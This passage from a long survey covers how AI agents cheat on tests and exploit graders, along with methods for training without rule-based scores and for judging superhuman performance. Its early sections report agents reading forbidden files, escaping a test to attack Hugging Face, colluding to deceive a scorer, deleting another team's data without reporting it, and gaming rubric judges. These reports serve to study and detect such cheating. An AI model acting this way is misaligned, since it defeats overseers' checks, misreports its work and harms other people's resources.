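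Confusion can't explain every case, though. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submitted designs, and its next action was to open the file containing them.

More capable agents may also be better at finding opportunities to cheat. On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models, and cheated less often after finding one. The first result is what we would expect if the newer models searched more. The second suggests that they were also more willing to cheat.

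Agents can act outside the test they are given. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

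### Cheating on ordinary work

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and the company repeated each variant five times.

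Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It freed the space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the test can't reliably rank models with similar scores, but it easily separates the best from the worst.

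Claude Opus 5.5 did far better than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on both Gray Swan's test and CheatBench. Cheating rates differ between the two tests because they give models different opportunities to cheat and define cheating differently. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train models on them. It pays for the public tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a possible conflict of interest.

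### Passing tests or writing acceptable code

SWE-bench Verified was long a standard test of AI programming. It gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and runs the project's tests on the model's solution. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave up on the benchmark in February 2026 for two reasons. Models had seen some of the problems during training, so they could gain points by remembering answers, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

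Agents can also look up information while they work. NIST, the US standards agency, uses SWE-bench Verified to illustrate "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in the real situation.

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, uses maintainers' standards as well as tests. More than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). They set criteria for correctness, the quality of the model's own tests, style and whether the change stays within the task. Software tests check some of these, and rubrics, or written lists of grading criteria, cover others.

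Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps this approach but uses larger tasks and stricter standards. A change scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion, meaning one that would lead a maintainer to refuse the change. Other changes earn a weighted share of the available points. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5% on this one, and Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%.

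The best reported score in November was 49.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The score isn't the share of changes that maintainers would accept. A model could score about 49% by clearing the blocking criteria on 70% of tasks and earning 70% of the points on those, or by writing perfect changes for half the tasks and unacceptable ones for the rest. Comparing the model with human programmers would also require a human baseline on the same tasks.

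### How far do the remedies help?

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent not to cheat. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the instructions in CheatBench, GPT-6 Astra's average cheating rate fell from 47% to 3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 75% to 59%. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Explicit prohibitions and warnings cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under the strictest instructions.

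Better tests reduce the number of faults an agent can exploit. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, another programming benchmark. This is a large improvement, although Cognition measured it on its own benchmark. A strong enough search may still find the remaining faults, unless a proof can replace the tests.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that hidden tests added very little to their ability to detect cheating, even though such tests should catch a program that merely stores the answers to the visible ones. A language model that reviewed the agent's work was highly effective in clear cases. Hidden tests also can't distinguish cheating from an ordinary bug, because either can make a program fail.

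Another approach is to plant a known shortcut and automatically record whether an agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses this method because human inspectors and model judges can both be unreliable. It reliably counts how often agents take the planted shortcuts, but it can miss shortcuts the researchers didn't anticipate.

Reviewing an agent's work becomes harder as the record gets longer. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes a Meta test of 169 records that average 264 commands each, typically with only one command that cheats. Claude Opus 5 was the best at finding those commands, with an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged commands that were cheating with the share of cheating commands that were flagged. If both shares were 65%, about a third of the commands it flagged would not be cheating, and it would miss about a third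 of the cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, treats the rates from its own automated monitor as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

Catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. When passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% of agents cheated before seeing anyone else's submission, and 94% did after seeing an accepted cheat. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it cheated afterward. Removing rejected work from the shared record might therefore help more than labeling it as rejected.

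Several graders can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose the earlier arithmetic used four graders with independent errors of the same size. Averaging their scores cuts the error's variance to a quarter, so a candidate with an average score of 4 has an expected true value of 4 / (1 + 1/4) = 3.2 instead of 2. If all four make the same mistake, the expected value stays at 2. Four copies of one model judge would probably share many errors, so a mix of software tests, model judges and human reviewers should be safer.

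The remaining option is to measure results closer to the goal, as DeepMind did with energy use in its cooling tests. For software, a company could check a year later whether a change was still in use and how many faults it had caused. But waiting a year for each result would make millions of practice attempts impossible. Whether a change is still in use is also a proxy, because bad code sometimes stays for years when people are afraid to change it.

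## What can train a system when no rule can score the result?

Programmers can write tests for software, though the tests miss some errors, but nobody can write tests for a wedding speech. A system learning to write speeches still needs a score after each attempt. Waiting to see whether the guests laugh would be too slow, so researchers use substitutes for the audience's reaction. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* arranges such methods by how much of the learning people still control. The table follows a similar order, and the method in its last row uses a rule again.

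| Substitute | Where the information comes from | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference ratings | People choose between answers | Cost, speed and what the raters notice |
| Reward model | A network trained to predict those choices | Answers unlike the ones people compared |
| Rubric applied by a model | Written criteria and the judge's reading of them | Anything the criteria omit or the judge misreads |
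| Self-judging | The system's own knowledge, often with a source document | Mistakes that the writer and the judge share |
| Rebuilt task | A fact that a game hides from its players | Winning the game may not require good work |

### From people's choices to a reward model

In preference-based training, people read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. This is easier than scoring each answer out of 100, but it is slow. A small training run might produce 100 rounds of 1,024 answers, and one person spending two minutes on each answer would need more than 3,400 hours.

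Developers therefore collect a limited number of comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a number, r. The usual version assumes that

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the Elo curve on a different scale. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, people should choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices people made. The network can then score any number of new answers, and reinforcement learning trains the system to raise that score. A related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no reward model because it trains the system directly on the pairs, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

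A reward model learns about people's preferences only from those comparisons. If the better speeches in the sample also happened to be longer, the network may reward length for its own sake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this problem in 2023 and found, according to *RubricArmor* (2026), that training against a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowers the score from a "gold" reward model, which stands in for true quality.

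### Rubrics and the models that apply them

A rubric replaces "Is this answer good?" with several narrower questions. For a medical answer, the criteria might be that it names the likely cause (weight 3), says when to see a doctor (weight 2) and avoids jargon (weight 1). A language model acting as judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and

reward = weight of the criteria met / total weight

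An answer that meets the first two criteria earns 5/6, or about 0.83. The score can be wrong if the judge misapplies a criterion or the rubric leaves out something important.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured the two problems separately. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three stronger models from different companies applied the same rubrics, but only as a check. Whenever the training judge credited the model with a newly met criterion, the researchers looked at whether all three panel models rejected that credit.

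With the weak judge, the share of rejected credits on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

The weak judge's scores rose throughout training, but the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

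The strong judge made fewer mistakes, but the rubrics were incomplete. When the panel of three judges compared medical answers using the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Completeness had risen by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while less than 9% went to checking that its claims were true or that it avoided unwanted content. Listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble is harder than listing the facts it should contain. The rubrics therefore encouraged adding material much more than cutting it. This explanation fits the results, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it by changing the weights.

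### Long training against a flawed judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows an answer's true quality, so it is hard to tell when a model has started exploiting its judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) addressed this by introducing a known bias. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise, and separately tracked the score without the bonus.

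The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments, starting between steps 68 and 478. Its HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge, but fell to 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. The model generally exploited a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in its good answers, probably because rewarding those answers also reinforced the feature.

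*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect this without planting anything. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from a different model family grades the same answers as the training judge. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably learning what the training judge favors. A fixed bias in the training judge could not explain this difference, because it would shift all of that judge's scores by the same amount. As a remedy, the paper proposes leaving out some criteria at random at each step, so that the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice.

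The dissenting judges in these experiments were also models. Mahmoud and colleagues report that their panel agreed with human experts about as well as human graders agreed with one another in earlier studies. People would therefore probably also have disliked the longer, less accurate answers, but no people judged them in the experiment.

Where people did rate the results, they often agreed with the model judges. *Writer-R1* (2026) reports that four experts' average score for a writing model rose from 0.592 to 0.741 after rubric-based training. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025), human experts gave their highest scores to greetings from a model trained with a model judge. So training with a model judge can produce writing people like better. Ratings of the finished model can't show whether further training would have reversed the gain.

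Creativity may be especially hard to judge. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed two families of models through each stage of their training. When asked which of two stories was more creative, every trained judge failed a basic check that the two original models had passed. The paper also cites earlier evidence that model judges give predictable text higher scores than people do. A system that learned to write more originally might therefore score no higher with such a judge.

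### When can a system learn from its own judgment?

In self-judging, the system scores its own answers, so it needs no outside judge. This usually requires the system to judge answers more reliably than it produces them. Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, call this difference the generation-verification gap. The gap is large for sudoku because checking a finished grid is much easier than filling it in.

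A simple model shows what the judge has to get right. Suppose a share p of a system's answers are good. It writes two answers and keeps the one it judges better. If one is good and the other bad, it chooses correctly with probability q. The chance of keeping a good answer is p² + 2p(1 − p)q, so

gain from judging = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

Suppose a system compares answers in pairs and keeps one from each, and q is the chance that it keeps the good answer when the other is bad. If half of all the answers are good and q is 0.85, then 67.5% of the answers it keeps are good, and training on them should help. If q is 0.5, judging adds nothing. If q is 0.4, only 45% of the kept answers are good, and training on them makes the system worse.

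A judge can be useful even if it is often wrong, provided it does better than chance on the system's own answers. Mistakes that the judge shares with the writer can make it do worse than chance. For example, a system that has learned a false date will write it in some answers and then rate those answers higher than the correct ones. To avoid this, the judge needs some advantage over the writer, such as information the writer didn't have.

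### SCOPE: judging with the source open

In *SCOPE* (2026), Kwan, Gema and colleagues give the judge a source article that the solver isn't given. They start with three copies of one language model. The challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it, such as a question that needs a long answer. The solver sees only the task and has to search for information. The judge, which never changes, reads the article, writes a rubric for the task and grades the solver's answers.

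The challenger earns most for tasks of medium difficulty. Leaving aside a smaller reward for using the right format,

reward for a task = 1 − 2 × |solver's average score − 0.5|

A task earns the full reward of 1 if the solver averages 0.5 on it, and 0.6 if the solver averages 0.7. As in Absolute Zero, a task earns nothing if the solver always fails or always succeeds completely. The solver then trains on tasks where it averages between 0.2 and 0.8.

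Kwan and colleagues ran three rounds of this training on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the results with those from training on about 9,000 tasks that people had selected. The scores are averages over eight tests of open-ended work, including research reports, medical advice and creative writing.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on selected tasks | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
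| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |

SCOPE raised scores by 5.4 to 10.4 points, roughly matching training on the selected tasks. A different model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the tests, so the gains don't just reflect learning what the training judge scored highly. Some of the first-round improvement may have come from learning to use the search tool.

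The challenger had to keep learning too. Between the first and third rounds, Qwen3-8B gained 3.4 points with the full method but only 0.8 when the researchers froze the challenger after the first round. The frozen challenger's tasks became too easy for the solver, whose average training score gradually rose to 0.71.

SCOPE also needed safeguards against cheating. Judges tend to give longer answers higher scores, so the researchers penalized excessive length. Without the penalty, Qwen3-8B wrote longer and longer answers and cut back its reasoning to make room for them. Its final score was 32.8, below its untrained score. Without a check that each task related to its article, the challenger drifted toward generic tasks, and the final score was 37.4.

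The researchers varied the size of the model that wrote the rubrics and the model that graded answers, to find out which mattered more. Changing the grader from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters moved the average by only 0.7 points. Using a 4-billion model to write the rubrics lowered it by 2.8 points, while using a 32-billion model raised it by just 0.5. The small model's rubrics often left out the article's specific facts, so almost any answer on the right topic could pass. The larger models' rubrics required particular dates, sums of money and names.

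### POP: learning only from the best and worst answers

POP, Huang and colleagues' method, also has one model write tasks, answers and rubrics from existing documents. The model writes up to 32 answers to each question and grades them all. It then trains once, using DPO, on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. POP doesn't train a challenger over several rounds, as SCOPE does.

The researchers tested POP on two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Scores rose by 0.8 to 4.9 points on tests of medical answers, creative writing and following instructions. The tests and tools differ from SCOPE's, so the smaller gains don't prove that POP is the weaker method.

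Training on only the top- and bottom-ranked answers makes up for unreliable grading. The model's full ranking of its medical answers had a correlation of just 0.34 with a stronger model's ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the stronger model rated the top answer at least as high as the bottom one in 85% of pairs. When the stronger model used rubrics written by medical experts instead, the correlation was 0.27 and the agreement was 79%. The model's grades for its own answers were also inflated, averaging 1.23 out of 2, compared with 0.95 from the stronger model. This inflation does little harm in POP because training uses only the order of the answers.

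SCOPE and POP seem to differ on whether rubrics or grading limits self-judging more. SCOPE's evidence that rubrics matter more is stronger because it measures how well the models performed after training. In POP, having the stronger model write the rubrics raised agreement on the pairs from 85.1% to 90.2%, while having it do the grading raised agreement to 93.1%. The larger gain from grading suggests that grading is the bigger problem, but some of the extra agreement was automatic because the same model also supplied the reference ranking. When it took over both jobs before training, POP's final score on medical answers barely changed.

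### SpyRL: turning writing into a game

In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ask the judges a question with a known answer. Their method, SpyRL, has five copies of a model play a version of *Who Is the Spy?*, a party game. In the summarization game, four players receive a complete document, and the spy receives one with 20% of the text missing. All five write a summary, read one another's summaries, and vote on who the spy is. The writing game works the same way, with a story prompt in place of the document.

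The program can check each vote because it chose the spy before the game began. A player earns 1 for a correct vote and 0 for a wrong one, so no one has to decide which summary is best.

The votes then determine the rewards for writing. The spy loses points for attracting more votes than the informed players' average, and the informed players share those points. An informed player who attracts more votes than the other informed players also loses points. Suppose the spy gets three votes, one informed player gets two and the other three get none. With the game's two constants set to 1, the spy scores −2.5, the suspected informed player scores −0.875 and the other three score 1.125 each, so the scores add up to zero.

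A rule scores the voting, but other copies of the model still judge the writing. The instructions tell voters to look for stories that are shallow, poorly constructed or unoriginal, which amounts to a rubric. According to the same instructions, the spy in the writing game saw no prompt at all, but according to the paper's main text, 20% of the prompt was missing.

The game doesn't seem to have discouraged originality, even though voters look for the story that doesn't fit with the others. Ten PhD students compared stories from a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training, without knowing which was which. They found the trained model's stories more novel in 80% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 84.5% on another, and preferred them overall in 80% and 85%, respectively.

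Wang, Shi and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter model had win rates of 75.4% on summarization and 77.3% on creative writing against the same model before training. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged the results. These figures show a clear improvement, but they don't compare the model with human writers or the best AI systems.

SpyRL did less well against a model trained on rubric grades from GPT-4o. It won 48.9% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 48.2% on the other, even though that model had trained for half as many rounds. SpyRL's advantage was that it avoided about $900 in grading fees.

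One version of SpyRL shows that training can make a model worse when the judging isn't reliable enough. SpyRL normally alternates between training the voters and training the writers, which raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics tests from 42.4 to 50.8. When the researchers trained both at once on mathematical tasks, the average fell from 42.4 to 35.3. They think the untrained voters were too often wrong about the spy, which gave the writers misleading rewards. The writers got worse, and their poor work then gave the voters less to learn from.

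### Has any of these methods surpassed the best human work?

The published results for SCOPE, POP and SpyRL show improvements in small models. They compare each trained model with an earlier version of itself, with similar models or, in one of POP's tests, with GPT-4. They don't compare any model with skilled human writers, so they can't establish superhuman performance. They also don't show how much the same training would help a much larger model.

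These methods also may not be able to keep improving a system as self-play does in Go. The rules of Go determine the winner however strong the players become. SCOPE's judge stays fixed, so once the solver's answers meet every criterion the judge can generate, a better answer gets no higher score. SpyRL's voters do improve, but they learn to detect missing information. If the spy wrote so well that even trained voters could only guess, their votes would no longer distinguish a good story from a better one.

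## How can superiority be shown without an opponent?

A test with a human-written answer key has the same limit as SCOPE's fixed judge, because an answer can't score higher for being better than the key. In a contest, the stronger player wins, and ratings or handicaps can then estimate the margin. But a system that sorts reviews into positive and negative has no opponent, so researchers ask people to label the reviews, treat those labels as correct, and count how often the system agrees. The system loses a point each time it is right and the labelers are wrong, even if it judges reviews better than they do.

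### The ceiling that labels set

Suppose each review has two possible labels and people choose the right one 90% of the time. If the system's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, it matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

score = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

Here a is the system's true accuracy and q is the accuracy of the labels, 0.9.

| System | True accuracy | Score against the labels |
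|---|---|---|
| As good as the labelers | 90% | 82% |
| Better than the labelers | 95% | 86% |
| Perfect | 100% | 90% |
| Copies every mistake in the labels | 90% | 100% |

The formula doesn't apply to the last system, because it makes the same mistakes as the labelers. It is no more accurate than they are, yet it scores ten points higher than the perfect system. Any system that scores above 90% on these labels must share some of the labelers' mistakes. In practice, nobody knows exactly how accurate the labels are, so nobody knows the highest score a system can reach without sharing those mistakes.

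### Superhuman reading scores

By 2023, language models had beaten the human score on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a popular set of tests of language understanding. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues examined where the human scores came from and concluded that those scores couldn't support claims of superhuman ability.

On most of the tasks, people had answered only a sample of the questions. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the models answered 3,245 and people answered 100. People scored 89.0% and the best of the five leading models scored 92.4%. With only 100 questions, the margin of error on the human score is about six points either way, which is larger than the 3.4-point gap between the two scores.

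Some people also had little reason to try hard. The workers who set the human score on ReCoRD, a reading task, earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the models' lead there, though they didn't test this.

The answer keys contained mistakes too. On a question about what changes the motion of a moving object, the key marked "Mass of the object" correct and "The object's mass" wrong.

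Other questions may have no single right answer. One task asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Tedeschi and colleagues asked 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen about six such pairs. For "the line was dead" and "a dedicated line," 14 said the meanings differed and 11 gave the official answer, that they were the same. The majority disagreed with the official answer on three of the six pairs. Six pairs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a person can lose points without misunderstanding either sentence.

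An earlier study by Nangia and Bowman tested how doubtful labels affected scores on GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. When they kept only the questions on which five people all agreed, people's scores rose relative to the models' by more than three points on average. On some tasks, the models scored lower on these clearer questions than on the full set. This suggests that the models had learned quirks of the labels, like the last system in the table above.

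Tedeschi and colleagues add that the same evidence can't show that people were still better than the models. Language models have improved enormously since then, but that doesn't fix the flaws in those comparisons.

### What a human baseline should report

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* and found that such problems were widespread. They judged the usual methods neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI models reliably. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), who include Wei, list the main faults as samples that are small or chosen for convenience, different test questions for people and models, and missing estimates of uncertainty.

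Wei and colleagues turned their recommendations into a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting a human baseline. A separate standard for chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), lists what developers should report about a baseline, including how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the machine's. Under that standard, developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference.

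Many benchmarks fall well short of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and language. Only 49 had a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit. A baseline without a stated time limit may still be sound, but readers can't tell whether people had ten seconds or ten minutes for each picture.

### One competition, several verdicts

Even a well-documented human baseline may not settle whether a system is superhuman. In 2025, Epoch AI held a competition at MIT to measure how well people do on FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. About 40 exceptional undergraduates and subject experts competed in eight teams, and each team had four and a half hours for 23 questions. They could search the internet and write code but couldn't use generative AI.

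OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the leading model on the benchmark, solved five of the questions, or 22%. Whether this beat people depends on how the human score is defined.

| Definition of the human score | People | o4-mini-medium |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 22% |
| Best team | 26% | 22% |
| Questions that at least one team solved | 35% | 22% |

The model leads the average team by less than one question. The average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do, because no team had experts in all four advanced subjects. Counting every question that any team solved overstates it, because people get eight attempts and the model gets one. If each team had an independent 10% chance of solving a question, at least one of the eight would solve it 57% of the time.

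Epoch AI also estimated how people would do on the whole benchmark, which has a smaller share of research-level questions. Adjusting for difficulty raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. The same adjustment gave the model about 37%, but it had scored only 19% on the full benchmark. The competition's easier questions were probably easier than usual for their level, so the adjusted human scores may be too high as well.

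More time would probably have helped the teams and could have changed the result again. The model spent 5 to 20 minutes on each problem, while participants who answered a survey had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favorite one. But Epoch AI had reduced the model's advantage by choosing questions that required less background knowledge or suited the participants' training.

These choices mattered because the scores were close. They hardly matter for the newest models, now that GPT-6 Astra has saturated even Tier 4, which is harder than anything in the competition.

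### Using agreement to estimate accuracy

FrontierMath has a reliable answer key, but many labeling tasks don't. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proposes a way to compare people and machines using only how often they agree.

Their method starts with a limit on human accuracy. Suppose two people are each right with probability h, and that one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right. Both are then right at least h² of the time, and whenever both are right, they agree. So their rate of agreement is at least h², which means that

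average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between people)

The second step sets a minimum for the machine:

machine accuracy ≥ agreement between the machine and the combined human label

The labelers' answers could be combined by majority vote. The estimate of the machine's minimum accuracy assumes that when the combined label is wrong, the machine is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the wrong one. If that minimum is above the upper limit on the average labeler's accuracy, the machine is more accurate than the average labeler.

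For example, suppose five people label a set of reviews, any two of them agree 81% of the time on average, and a machine agrees with their majority vote 94% of the time. The limit on human accuracy is √0.81, or 90%. This simple version is exact only if all five are equally accurate. A stricter version also counts each person's agreement with themselves, which is always 100%:

√((5 + 20 × 0.81) / 25) = 92.1%

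The machine's minimum of 94% is above both limits, so it passes, although nobody has established the correct label for a single review.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to existing models. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model SemBERT agreed with the combined labels 91.9% of the time, while the simple human limit was 87.9%. The test had 10,000 examples, and the method gave over 99.9% confidence that the model was better. On a test of whether sentences are positive or negative, StructBERT agreed with the combined labels 97.1% of the time, against a limit of 93.9%, but with only 1,821 examples the confidence was 62%.

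That confidence accounts for chance variation in the examples, but not for errors in the assumptions. If people share mistakes, they agree more often, which raises the human limit and makes the test harder for the machine to pass. But if the machine shares people's mistakes, its estimated minimum accuracy can be too high. The machine in the earlier table that copies every faulty label would have an estimated minimum of 100%, although it is right only 90% of the time.

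Xu and colleagues checked the assumptions on images of 20 to 40 colored shapes, where the task was to name the most common color or shape. Both assumptions held, but those models had learned from generated images, so they had little opportunity to pick up labelers' habits. Language models often train on labels from the same kind of workers who label the test. Tedeschi and colleagues describe models that did surprisingly well at judging whether one sentence follows from another after seeing only the second. The models used clues that the workers had unintentionally left in their wording. SemBERT's certificate is therefore weaker than its confidence figure suggests. To check the assumptions, Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of reliable answers wherever possible.

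The certificate also compares the machine only with the average labeler, so it can't show that the machine is better than the best labeler or than an expert who never took part.

### Catching a machine in a contradiction

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for answers that can't all be right. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong. Someone can find this error without waiting for the tournament or knowing more about football than the forecaster.

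Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 to +1, as AlphaGo Zero does. Rotating a chessboard changes nothing if there are no pawns and castling is impossible, so the rating should stay the same. Playing the only legal move shouldn't change the expected result either. Leela ran 400 steps of search on each position, which is enough for superhuman play.

| Change that shouldn't matter | Positions | Rating differs by more than 0.05 | Rating differs by more than 0.5 |
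|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but even 0.09% of 200,000 positions is about 180. In one position from a master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate of Black's chance fell to zero because the move let White force checkmate.

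Eight times as much search reduced failures only by a factor of three to seven. Fluri and colleagues also used a program that altered positions to make the contradictions worse, and it found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. Similarly, the trained adversary found weaknesses in KataGo that ordinary games had missed.

The method also works where machines aren't yet better than people. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

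Consistency checks can prove that a system has made an error, but not that its answers are right. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question always gives an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%, yet its forecasts are useless. Training a system to pass particular checks may not help much. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, the share of serious contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

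Consistency checks can disprove a claim of perfect judgment, but they can't establish superiority on their own. People contradict themselves too, so a comparison would have to include the same checks on people.

### Changing the comparison

Romero and colleagues want to replace separate baselines for each test with scales based on the whole world's population. If a share p of all people would succeed at a task, its difficulty is

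level = −log_B(p)

If the scale's base, B, is 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in 1,000 can do is at level 3. A task that only one living person could do would be at about 9.9. On such a scale, scores in reasoning and memory would be comparable.

Finding p is hard because nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world. Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate it from smaller groups' results and descriptions of who was in them. To check the estimates, they had the models predict a full sample's results from those of one part of it, such as the younger participants. On one set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On an international school test, they were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true results at between about 0.5 and 0.7, while the smaller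 groups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83. The models' adjustments seem to have made the estimates worse on the school test, and estimating results for the whole world is harder still.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school as a baseline. People and machines would take the same private tests of ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Each machine's profile would show the percentage of people it outperforms on each faculty.

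This would fix many of the faults that Wei and colleagues found, but it would compare machines with typical adults. A sample of 1,000 people has only about a 0.1% chance of including someone with a one-in-a-million talent. Burnell and colleagues accept that even a machine in the 99th percentile on every faculty would need further testing, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

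In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose testing people and machines together. They argue that benchmarks influence what developers build, so tests that set machines against people encourage systems that replace workers. A team test would also measure how much people learn and whether they rely on the machine only when they should. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues showing that a more accurate system can make a team less effective if people can't predict when it will fail.

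Testing with real participants can be expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing machines alone first, then with simulated people, and using real participants mainly for systems close to release. They acknowledge that simulated people probably tire less and show fewer biases than real ones.

Team tests could also provide evidence of superiority by showing whether skilled people can still improve the machine's work, as in correspondence chess. But someone must score the team's answers, so the problem of the answer key remains.

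### Dependable performance

An average score also doesn't show how reliably a machine can repeat its success. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has an 89% chance of getting four questions in a row right and a 5% chance of getting 100 in a row right.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 models could give the right answer every time to 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question several times.

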